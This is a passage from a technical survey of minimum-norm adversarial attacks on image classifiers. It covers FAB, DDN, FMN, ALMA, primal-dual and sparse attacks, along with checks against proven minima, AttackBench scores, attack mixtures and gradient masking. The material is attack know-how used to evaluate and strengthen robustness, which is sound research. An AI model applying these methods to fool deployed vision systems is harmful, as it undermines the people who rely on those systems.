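Croce and Hein designed FAB to correct this drift away from the original. Each step linearises the boundary at the current image, as DeepFool does, but then finds two points on it: A, the nearest to the current image, and B, the nearest to the original. The next image is a mixture of the two:

next image = (1 − α)·A + α·B

Because A and B both lie on the same flat approximation of the boundary, so does every mixture of them. The weight α is the current image's distance to this flat boundary divided by the sum of the two images' distances, up to a fixed maximum. α is small when the current image is close to the boundary, because the approximation is accurate there and may be poor near B.

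After each success, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. The table shows FAB's steps on the bent boundary, with a maximum α of 0.1. It omits the small extra push that FAB adds to each step to help the image cross the boundary, and a margin of zero counts as a success.

| Step | New image | Distance | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.480, 0.460) | 0.200 | 0.240 | fails |
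| 2 | (0.400, 0.444) | 0.246 | 0 | succeeds |
| 3 | (0.400, 0.418) | 0.232 | 0 | succeeds |
| 4 | (0.400, 0.396) | 0.222 | 0.014 | fails |
| 5 | (0.399, 0.400) | 0.224 | 0 | succeeds |

After five steps, FAB is almost exactly at the corner. On a real network, its points are often slightly off the boundary, so it finishes by searching the line between its best image and the original for the point where the line crosses the boundary. This search takes three forward passes.

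Croce and Hein checked that both changes help on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. Mixing in point B alone improved on DeepFool. When they kept the backward step but set α to zero, the attack was weaker than the full version with the same number of restarts.

FAB has no step size to tune. Like the DLR loss, it is unaffected by scaling or shifting the logits, so the large logits of defensive distillation don't stop it, at least in exact arithmetic. It still depends on gradients that describe the nearby boundary, which is why it failed completely on the CIFAR-10 defence with discontinuous outputs.

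Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, object that at each step FAB has to solve an optimisation problem that takes relatively long. But Croce and Hein say that finding A and B takes much less time than running the network, unless the network is shallow. The number of classes may affect the running time more, since comparing every wrong class's boundary requires a gradient for each. The targeted version in AutoAttack avoids this by following one wrong class per run.

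*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) separates the two tasks that FAB combines. Its boundary projection attack first reaches the boundary quickly, then reduces the distortion while moving along it.

### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Rony and colleagues avoid estimating the distance to the boundary. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the perturbation at a chosen L2 length ε and changes that length after each attempt:

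- If the current image fools the classifier, multiply ε by 1 − γ.
- If it doesn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.

In both cases DDN also takes a step along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales the perturbation to the new length. It normalises the gradient first, so the step doesn't shrink when the classifier is very confident. The step length falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

This moves the image along the boundary as well as towards it. Shrinking the radius pulls the image straight towards the original, while the gradient step pushes it at right angles to the boundary. The two moves lie along the same line only if the boundary is tangent to the sphere of radius ε, as it is at the nearest point of a smooth boundary. Otherwise, together they move the image along the boundary.

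Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05. Suppose that in the original two-pixel example DDN has found the right direction and succeeds at a radius of 1. After 32 reductions of 5%, the radius is 0.194 and the attack fails. A 5% increase to 0.203 makes it succeed, and the next reduction makes it fail again. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 0.9975, so the successful distances fall slowly towards 0.2.

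The value 0.05 was chosen because computers store images in discrete brightness levels. Over 100 steps, reductions of 5% can shrink a radius of 1 to about 0.006, or one and a half levels. DDN rounds the image at every step, so this is small enough to find a change of one level in a single pixel value.

The table compares average L2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values of c.

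| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner distance | Carlini–Wagner gradients per image | DDN distance, 100 steps | DDN distance, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 54,007 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of Carlini–Wagner's perturbation length on MNIST and found shorter perturbations on the other two datasets, although it failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet photographs. DDN attacked all 1,000 photographs in less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. Carlini–Wagner's search over c was therefore slow, and on ImageNet it also produced perturbations well above the minimum length.

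DeepFool did surprisingly well on ImageNet, with a median L2 distance of 0.266 compared with 0.319 for 1,000 steps of DDN, though it failed on 1.5% of the photographs. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because DDN's distances are for images rounded to whole brightness levels. An L2 distance of 0.266 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour photograph changes each value by about an eighth of a level. Rounding would erase changes that small, so DDN had to make larger changes to fewer values.

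DDN is also fast enough to use in adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the nearest adversarial images DDN could find, with the perturbation capped at a maximum length. The network's robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 was 87.2%, compared with 67.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This comparison favours DDN, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against L∞ attacks.

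DDN's main limitation is that it works only for the L2 norm. Pintor and colleagues explain that stretching every perturbation to length ε causes problems under other norms, especially sparse ones, because it restricts how the attack can explore nearby images.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞ in Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). Their attack also adjusts a radius ε, but treats it as an upper limit, so a perturbation can be shorter than ε. FMN projects a perturbation back only if it is too long. Before each step, it sets the radius by one of three rules:

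- If no image has fooled the classifier yet, ε = ‖δ‖_p + g / ‖∇g‖_q, where g is the current margin, ∇g is its gradient and q marks the dual norm.
- If an earlier image succeeded but the current one fails, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current image succeeds, multiply ε by 1 − γ, or use the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

FMN then takes a gradient step to lower the margin, projects the perturbation onto the new radius and clips the pixels. Both γ and the step length shrink during the run, so the oscillations around the boundary get smaller.

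The first rule uses the linear distance formula, so in the two-pixel example FMN finds the right radius from a single gradient. This radius is 0.2 for L2, 1/7 for L∞ and 1/4 for L1. Under L2 and L∞, a gradient step of length 1 followed by projection also gives the exact perturbation. L1 needs a second step because FMN follows the ordinary gradient whatever the norm. Its first projected perturbation is (−0.025, 0.225), which leaves a margin of 0.025. At the next radius, 0.256, projection puts the whole change on the second pixel and the attack succeeds.

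FMN can still settle at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. In the earlier one-pixel network with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.9, the first rule gives a radius of 0.4 from t = 0.5, and the gradient leads to 0.9. The attack then keeps adjusting its radius near that boundary and never finds the one at 0.3. As an optional fix, FMN can start from an image that the classifier already puts in another class and run a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to get near the boundary. Starting from a black pixel, this search would find the boundary at 0.3, but starting from a white pixel would lead back to 0.9.

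Because the steps shrink over the run, the result also depends on the run's planned length. An attacker who stops a 1,000-step run halfway gets a different result from a 500-step run, since the steps are still large at that point. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius so that the first steps can explore without limit.

### Changing the penalty weight during the run

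Another way to avoid the search over c is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight at every step. For L2, consider the function:

‖δ‖₂² + λ·g(x + δ)

Here λ, called a multiplier, does the same job as c. A simple rule for updating it is:

λ ← max(λ + ρ·g(x + δ), 0)

The constant ρ sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the classifier is right, because the margin is positive, and this strengthens the push towards the boundary. Once the classifier is wrong, the margin is negative and λ falls, so the distortion term can pull the image back towards the original.

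In the two-pixel example, the best perturbation for a given λ leaves a margin of 1 − 12.5λ. Starting from λ = 0 with ρ = 0.04, the rule gives λ = 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075, and the margin halves each time. The multiplier approaches 0.08, the critical value of c from the Carlini–Wagner attack, without the need for a series of separate guesses.

Augmented Lagrangian methods combine a multiplier of this kind with an extra penalty for violating the constraint. The standard version uses nested loops, finding the best perturbation for each value of λ before changing it. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), this was too inefficient to compete with existing attacks, which might explain why nobody had used it to attack models.

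The paper's own attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together, without running the inner search to convergence. It smooths the multiplier with a moving average to reduce the effect of any one misleading step. It also adapts the step size to the distance it is minimising.

ALMA doesn't need a projection for each norm, so it can minimise distances other than L1 and L2. The paper names CIEDE2000 (which measures colour difference), SSIM (which compares local image structure) and LPIPS (which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images). Lp norms match human vision poorly, and ALMA is one of the few attacks here that can address this problem.

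When λ and the perturbation are updated together, each change to λ is based on a perturbation that isn't yet the best one for the current λ. If the gradient is nearly flat for many steps, the margin stays positive and λ keeps rising. λ may then be far too large when the gradient grows again, and the search becomes greedy, like a Carlini–Wagner run with a very large c.

Primal-dual attacks use the same basic idea, lowering the objective by changing the perturbation (the primal variable) while adjusting the multiplier (the dual variable). Scionis and colleagues use Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) for L2 and Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) for all four norms. A proximal step handles a norm that has no usable gradient by solving a small problem exactly. For L1, it shrinks the magnitude of every entry of the perturbation by the same amount, stopping at zero.

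### Sparse perturbations

L0 is the hardest norm for all these methods because it counts the changed pixels and ignores the size of each change. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.1 still adds 1 to the count, and the pixel stops counting only when its change is exactly 0. The gradient of the count is zero wherever it exists, so an attack can't use it to choose which pixels to restore.

FMN gets round this with its projection, which keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero. Another attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth function:

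Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Shrinking the larger change slightly hardly affects the sum, while shrinking the smaller one lowers it noticeably. The attack therefore removes small changes and leaves large ones mostly alone. It also sets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure, much as DDN adjusts its radius. If the change to a pixel reaches zero early, it may stay there even if it is part of a smaller solution, so σ-zero can still miss the minimum.

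PDPGD's usual L0 step also keeps large changes and removes small ones. Scionis and colleagues replaced it with a step based on the sum of |δ_i|^(2/3) because the new step gave sparser perturbations. This sum is a compromise between counting the changes and adding up their sizes.

L1 has a useful gradient almost everywhere, and its solutions also tend to be sparse. In the two-pixel example, the smallest L1 perturbation changes only the second pixel, by 0.25. If no pixel may change by more than 0.15, the second pixel lowers the margin by 0.6, the first has to lower it by the other 0.4, and the total change rises to 0.283. Concentrating the change makes the perturbation only 12% smaller here, and the difference should be smaller still if many pixels have similar gradients.

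Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this on real networks. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and added a cap on the change to each pixel value. They ran SLIDE and the L1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN on six ordinary networks. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

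This cap was at most 32 brightness levels, and it was 4 or fewer in three combinations that paired Auto-PGD with ImageNet or CIFAR-100 networks. The median attack kept 97% of its success, though that figure means little by itself because the selection rule required at least 95%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. Shirian and colleagues measure this number as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount.

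The cap reduced the largest change even when both versions of Auto-PGD used the same amount of the budget. On an ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped version on each image with the same total change as its capped counterpart. The median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it.

This only works if the attack applies the cap while it searches. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16 levels, FMN succeeded about 92% of the time when it applied the cap at every step. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped its finished perturbations, success fell to 3.8%, probably because a minimum-norm attack stops just across the boundary, so removing even a little of the perturbation usually moves the image back to the original side.

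Weak baselines also affect some of the comparisons. On one ImageNet network, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial images. A retention rate measured against the uncapped result therefore understates the cap's effect.

With a cap of 32 levels, Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success on a network adversarially trained for L1 robustness. On two networks adversarially trained for L∞ robustness, every cap reduced its success by more than 5%. Shirian and colleagues didn't test FMN on any of these networks. Concentrated changes therefore seem unnecessary for most L1 attacks on ordinary networks, but this may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

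### Auto-PGD without a fixed budget

Scionis and colleagues combined the fixed-budget and minimum-norm approaches in a new version of Auto-PGD. They observed that Auto-PGD was among the best attacks for L1 and L∞ even though the attacker has to choose the budget in advance. Their version keeps Auto-PGD's gradient steps and projections but adjusts the radius separately for each image during a single run.

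The attack sets its first radius with the linear distance formula, as in FMN. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the length of the best perturbation found so far, and after a failure it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller as the run goes on.

Auto-PGD normally starts with a step size of twice the budget. If the radius halved and the step size stayed the same, each step would be four times the radius, so the new version scales the step size with the radius. At checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial image. For L1, it keeps Auto-PGD's exact projection and Auto-PGD's rule for choosing how many pixel values to change.

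The table compares the attacks. Its step counts come from published tests and are not fixed requirements. Each attack also keeps the current image between steps.

| Attack | Distances | What it adjusts instead of searching over c | What else it keeps during a run | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L2 and other Lp norms | the linearised boundary | nothing | usually under 3 |
| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | the linearised boundary and the pull towards the original | best image | 100 |
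| DDN | L2 | radius | best image | 100 to 1,000 |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | radius | best image | 500 |
| ALMA | L1, L2, perceptual distances | multiplier | averaged multiplier | 500 |
| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | multiplier | multiplier | 500 |
| σ-zero | L0 | threshold for small changes | best image | 500 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD | L1, L2, L∞ | radius and step size | best image, recent progress | 500 |

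For most of these attacks, 500 steps take 1,000 passes, a small fraction of the computation in a full Carlini–Wagner search. Unlike the original Auto-PGD, the minimum-norm version also estimates the whole robustness–perturbation curve in a single run. Scionis and colleagues run it with both cross-entropy and DLR, add random restarts, and combine it with other attacks from the table, because the attack that finds the shortest perturbation differs between images.

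## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance. For small networks, researchers can compute the true minimum and measure how far an attack's distance exceeds it. For larger networks, they compare each attack with the best result from any known attack.

### Checking Carlini–Wagner against proven minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues took ten MNIST digits and attacked each one towards all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 cases per network and norm. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then used Reluplex in a binary search between zero and the distance the attack had found. At each midpoint, Reluplex either proved that no adversarial image existed within that distance or produced one. The search stopped once the remaining interval was shorter than 0.001.

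This takes about six halvings from an L∞ distance of 0.042 and about 13 from an L1 distance of 6.44. Encoding the L1 norm also adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The networks had only 24 neurons in each hidden layer and about 20,000 weights, but many searches still timed out. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex solved.

| Training and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average gap |
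|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps of the individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances. The second row covers only six cases, too few to support a conclusion. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average.

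The gap varied, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. If the attack did badly on a digit for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9, the proven minima on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's L∞ distances. Gradient descent found the true minimum if it began with a small step in the right direction, but starting with a random step helped little. Restarts may therefore fail to fix the worst cases, since an attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance.

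The solved cases were also easier than the rest. On the ordinary network, the average Carlini–Wagner L∞ distance was 0.042 for the 38 solved cases and works out at about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved ones, where the gap from the true minimum is unknown. The experiment also left out L2, the norm Carlini and Wagner designed their main attack for.

An attack that overestimates distances can still compare two networks fairly if the error is similar on both. In the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex solved on both networks, adversarial training raised the average proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average Carlini–Wagner distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In seven of these cases, though, adversarial training shortened the minimum, by 12.8% on average.

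### Exact robust accuracy on larger networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found exact answers two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Their method describes the network with linear constraints and a few variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input a, which always lies between l and u, and output y. With a switch s that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are:

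y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ a − l(1 − s)

Setting s = 0 forces y to be zero, and setting s = 1 forces it to equal a. For example, if l = −2, u = 3 and a = 1, then s = 1 gives y = 1. Setting s = 0 is impossible here, because y would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1.

A ReLU needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the attack's budget. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 needed a switch at an L∞ budget of 0.1. With so few switches, checking every digit in the MNIST test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

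Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD's results with the exact error rate, but did not test Carlini–Wagner. The table shows four networks with this design, each trained for a different budget by a method that lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| L∞ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
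|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at the smallest budget and by almost ten at the largest. A small, fully connected network trained against PGD and tested at a budget of 0.1 gave a result similar to the first row, with PGD finding 88% of the vulnerable images.

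Most of the misses were images whose minimum distance was only slightly below the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if its random starting point leads downhill to an adversarial image, and fewer starting points do so when the nearest adversarial image is close to the edge of the budget. They used a single start per image for this analysis, so restarts would probably recover some of the misses. They also warn that someone could train a network so that many images have minimum distances just below the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

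Finding the exact minimum distance is harder than checking whether an adversarial example exists within a small fixed budget, because a small budget limits which ReLUs can switch. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could find the exact minimum L1 distance only for smaller MNIST networks.

When the exact minimum takes too much computation to find, a certified lower bound limits how far it can be below an attack's result. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated both for ten MNIST digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. The weak lower bounds probably account for most of this gap. On Tjeng and colleagues' small networks, the best certified L∞ bound was less than half the exact minimum,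 whereas Carlini–Wagner's L∞ distances were only about 12% longer than the minimum.

### Comparing each attack with the best of a pool

Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers are too large for exact checks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, instead ran many attacks on each image and used the shortest successful perturbation as the reference. They then scored every attack by how close its robustness–perturbation curve came to the curve for these shortest perturbations:

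optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pool's best results fool the classifier on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the pool's best curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores zero.

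The earlier example had five images with minimum distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.12. If these are the pool's best results, ε₀ is 0.12 and A* is their average, 0.048. An attack whose distances are all 10% too long has an area of 0.0504, counting any distance above ε₀ as 0.12. Its optimality is (0.096 − 0.0504) / (0.096 − 0.048), or 95%.

This score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the last distance were 0.5 instead of 0.12, the same 10% error would give an optimality of 99.1%. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the attack's distances are within 1% of the best ones. The attack could also fail on the hardest image without lowering its score, since a failure is counted as a distance of ε₀.

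Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image. After that, the benchmark returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could finish running but make no further progress. Fixed-budget attacks had to split the 2,000 passes among ten runs with different perturbation budgets (ε). The search doubled or halved ε until it bracketed the boundary, then switched to binary search.

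On CIFAR-10, the best average optimality was 98.4% for L0 (σ-zero), 93.2% for L1 (PDPGD), 92.9% for L2 (DDN, level with Auto-PGD) and 97.6% for L∞ (targeted Auto-PGD). On ImageNet, the best attack for each norm scored at least 98%. No attack matched the best result in the pool on every image. Nearly all the leading attacks normalised or projected the gradient, so their step length didn't depend on the gradient's size. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

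Carlini–Wagner did well even though Cinà and colleagues cut its search to fit 2,000 passes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its best L2 version scored 96.0%, compared with 98.9% for the leading attacks. Much of its usual computation therefore seems to improve its results only slightly on such a network.

Two versions of the same attack could differ more in score than two different attacks. The original L1 version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The Toolbox version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, one library's L2 version scored 95.9% and the original 36.2%. The library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy.

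Some scores for failing programs look wrong. On one CIFAR-10 network, a version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it can't have searched for anything. By the formula it should score zero, but its published score is 62.4%. This doesn't affect the leading attacks, but it makes the bottom of the ranking less reliable.

### Choosing a mixture of attacks

Because different attacks do best on different images, Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each model and norm. They chose the mixtures of attacks using 17 of the models and kept the other 13 for testing.

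Their pool contained the minimum-norm attacks from the previous section, except DeepFool and FAB. Each could run in its ordinary form or aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most could also restart from five random points. A single run could use up to 1,000 passes. The selection procedure works as follows:

1. Start with no passes assigned to any run.
2. For each possible run, calculate how much the average optimality would rise if it received more passes, in multiples of 100.
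3. Make the change with the largest gain per added pass.
4. Repeat until the budget is used up or no change helps.

For example, adding 100 passes for a gain of 0.2 points is better than adding 500 for a gain of 0.5 points. The procedure never removes passes, so the mixture for 4,000 passes is part of the one for 8,000, which is part of the one for 12,000. A user can run the smallest mixture first and extend it later.

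At 12,000 passes, between 73% and 85% of the budget, depending on the norm, goes to restarts and targeted runs, which search again around the same image. The L2 mixture leaves out DDN, although DDN tied for first for that norm on CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench*. A strong attack can add little to a mixture that already finds the same perturbations.

The next table gives results for the 13 held-out models. The first four columns of figures are average optimality scores. The averages for AutoAttack and for 8,000 passes were calculated from the individual models' scores. The last two columns give the number of models on which the 12,000-pass mixture matched or beat AutoAttack.

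| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The mixtures' average scores on the 17 models used to choose them and on the 13 held-out models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the mixtures weren't overfitted to the first group. Under L0, where AutoAttack can't be used for comparison, the 12,000-pass mixture scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on every model.

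The whole-curve comparison favours the mixtures in two ways. Each AutoAttack run gives robust accuracy at only one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. This may misstate the area. The reference distances also come from the same pool as the mixtures and don't include AutoAttack's results.

Comparing the attacks at a single standard budget avoids both problems, though it suits AutoAttack's design. At that budget, the mixtures lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1, but 0.2 points less under L∞. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy under L2 was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the mixture.

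The computation used by AutoAttack and the mixtures is difficult to compare directly. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 passes per image on the held-out models at the standard budgets, and generally used more on robust models. The mixtures have a fixed limit on passes but give the whole curve. That limit doesn't include running every attack in the pool on the selection models to choose the mixtures.

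Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest mixture to reject weak defences early. Extra passes can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established model's curve after 12,000, more passes on the new model can't change the order. This shows only that the new model is worse by this measurement, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound that a stronger attack might lower.

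The same caution applies to every optimality score, because the reference is the best result in the pool, not the true minimum. If every attack in the pool returned distances at least 10% too long on every image, the best of them could still score 100%. Adding a better attack to the pool would lower the scores of all the others, even though those attacks had not changed.

### How gradient masking misleads an attack

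The attacks in these pools all rely on gradients, so a defence that makes gradients uninformative can mislead all of them at once. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures don't evaluate such defences faithfully. Gradients can fail in several ways:

- **Vanishing gradients.** The gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, as with the large logits of defensive distillation.
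- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step that has no useful gradient. If it rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass.
- **Random gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random each time it runs. Suppose a gradient entry has a true value of 0.02 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. One measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 400 measurements has it about 98% of the time.

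In all three cases, adversarial images may be as close as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called the problem "obfuscated gradients" and broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Adversarial training with PGD held up much better in their tests, and the Reluplex results above confirm on a small network that this training moves most adversarial images further away.

*AttackBench* includes a CIFAR-10 network that shows how masking affects different attacks. The network's defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's final scores jump. The gradient describes only how those scores change between jumps. The table compares L2 optimality scores on this network with those on an ordinary one.

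| Attack | Ordinary network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| FMN | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 83.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 37.6% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.9% |

A researcher who used only FAB would conclude that the second network was extremely robust. FAB probably overestimates the robustness because, like DeepFool, it uses the size of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a series of jumps brings it to zero at a distance of 0.1, but its slope between jumps is only 0.01. The linear formula then gives a distance of 0.5/0.01 = 50, which is 500 times the true distance. Auto-PGD and DDN use only the gradient's direction, and FMN uses the linear formula only until its first success.

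A common check on an attack is to let it make changes of any size. It could then replace the whole image, so a success rate below 100% suggests that something is wrong with the attack. With no limit on distance, FAB succeeded on 98.2% of the images here and DeepFool on all of them, so this check would have given little reason to suspect either attack. But their perturbations were far longer than necessary, so the distances have to be checked as well as the success rate.

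Another check is to look at every image the attack visited. According to Cinà and colleagues, *Indicators of Attack Failure* showed that some programs return the last image of a run even if an earlier one was better. The one-pixel network with margin |t − 0.6| − 0.01 shows how this can hide a success. Starting from t = 0.5 with steps of 0.034, PGD reaches 0.602 on the third step and fools the network. The next step returns to 0.568, which the network classifies correctly, and the attack then alternates between the two. A run of 100 steps fools the network 49 times but ends at 0.568, so a program that returns only the last image reports a failure. *AttackBench* avoids this by saving the best image found during each run.

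Running several different attacks is a further safeguard. In the table, the first six attacks are within three points of one another on the ordinary network but almost 95 points apart on the masked one. A gap that large suggests the gradients may be misleading. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all seven attacks use gradients and could share the same error. Auto-PGD's 95.8% shows only that it came close to the best of the seven. A gradient-free attack gives a more independent check, as Square Attack did on the CIFAR-10 defence with discontinuous outputs.

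## Why each input is attacked in isolation

Every attack described so far is stateless, meaning that its result on an image depends only on the model, the image and its label, settings chosen beforehand and fresh random numbers. Attacking the images in a different order therefore makes no difference, apart from chance. These attacks build up and use a lot of information while working on one image, but they carry none of it over to the next.

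### What an attack discards

When Carlini–Wagner and related attacks move to a new image, they reuse none of the values stored for the last one. A Carlini–Wagner run stores the current perturbation, the best adversarial image so far, the weight c and the range in which the best c must lie. Adam adds two running averages for every pixel value, one of the gradient and one of its square, which set the size of each step. Together these come to more than a million numbers for a 299 by 299 colour photograph. Besides the perturbation, Auto-PGD stores a step size and a record of recent progress, DDN and FMN store a radius, and ALMA stores a multiplier.

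The program *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), which implements the L2 attack, starts every image with c = 0.001 and a search range from 0 to 10¹⁰. It multiplies c by ten until an attack succeeds, then switches to binary search. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.3), where the critical value of c is 0.08, nine exact searches would narrow the range to between 0.0789 and 0.0803. The program would still start the next image at c = 0.001.

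The program also discards information between searches on the same image. Before trying each new value of c, it resets Adam's averages and sets the perturbation back to zero. The next search therefore uses only whether the last value succeeded, even after 10,000 steps. The reset is a design choice, since Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L∞ attacks start each run from the previous solution.

### Attacking a batch of images

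*nn robust attacks*, Carlini and Wagner's published code, has a batch-size setting for attacking many images at once. The images in a batch may seem to share a search, because Carlini's program minimises a single number for all of them:

Σ_i [ ‖δ_i‖₂² + c_i · f(x_i + δ_i) ]

But a batch of 100 images is still 100 separate searches run in parallel. Each δ_i appears in only one term of the sum, so its gradient is the same as if image i were attacked alone. Each image also has its own c_i, and Adam keeps separate running averages of the gradient for each pixel value.

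Details of the software can accidentally link inputs attacked in the same batch. Carlini's program has an optional early stop, off by default in one published copy, which checks progress ten times per search and ends the search if the total loss has fallen by less than 0.01% since the last check. Suppose 100 images each have a loss of 1, and only one is still improving. If its loss falls to 0.995, the total falls by only 0.005%, so the search stops for every image, even though it would have continued if that image had been attacked alone.

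Batch normalisation is a more serious case. This common type of layer rescales each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It calculates both from the current batch during training but uses stored values in normal use. If someone attacks a network that is still in training mode, the images affect one another. For example, three images with feature values of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2, so the middle one becomes 0. If an attack raises the last value from 3 to 6, the middle one becomes −0.46, although that image hasn't changed. An adversarial image found this way may stop working when the network processes it alone, so the attacker should test each result on its own in normal mode.

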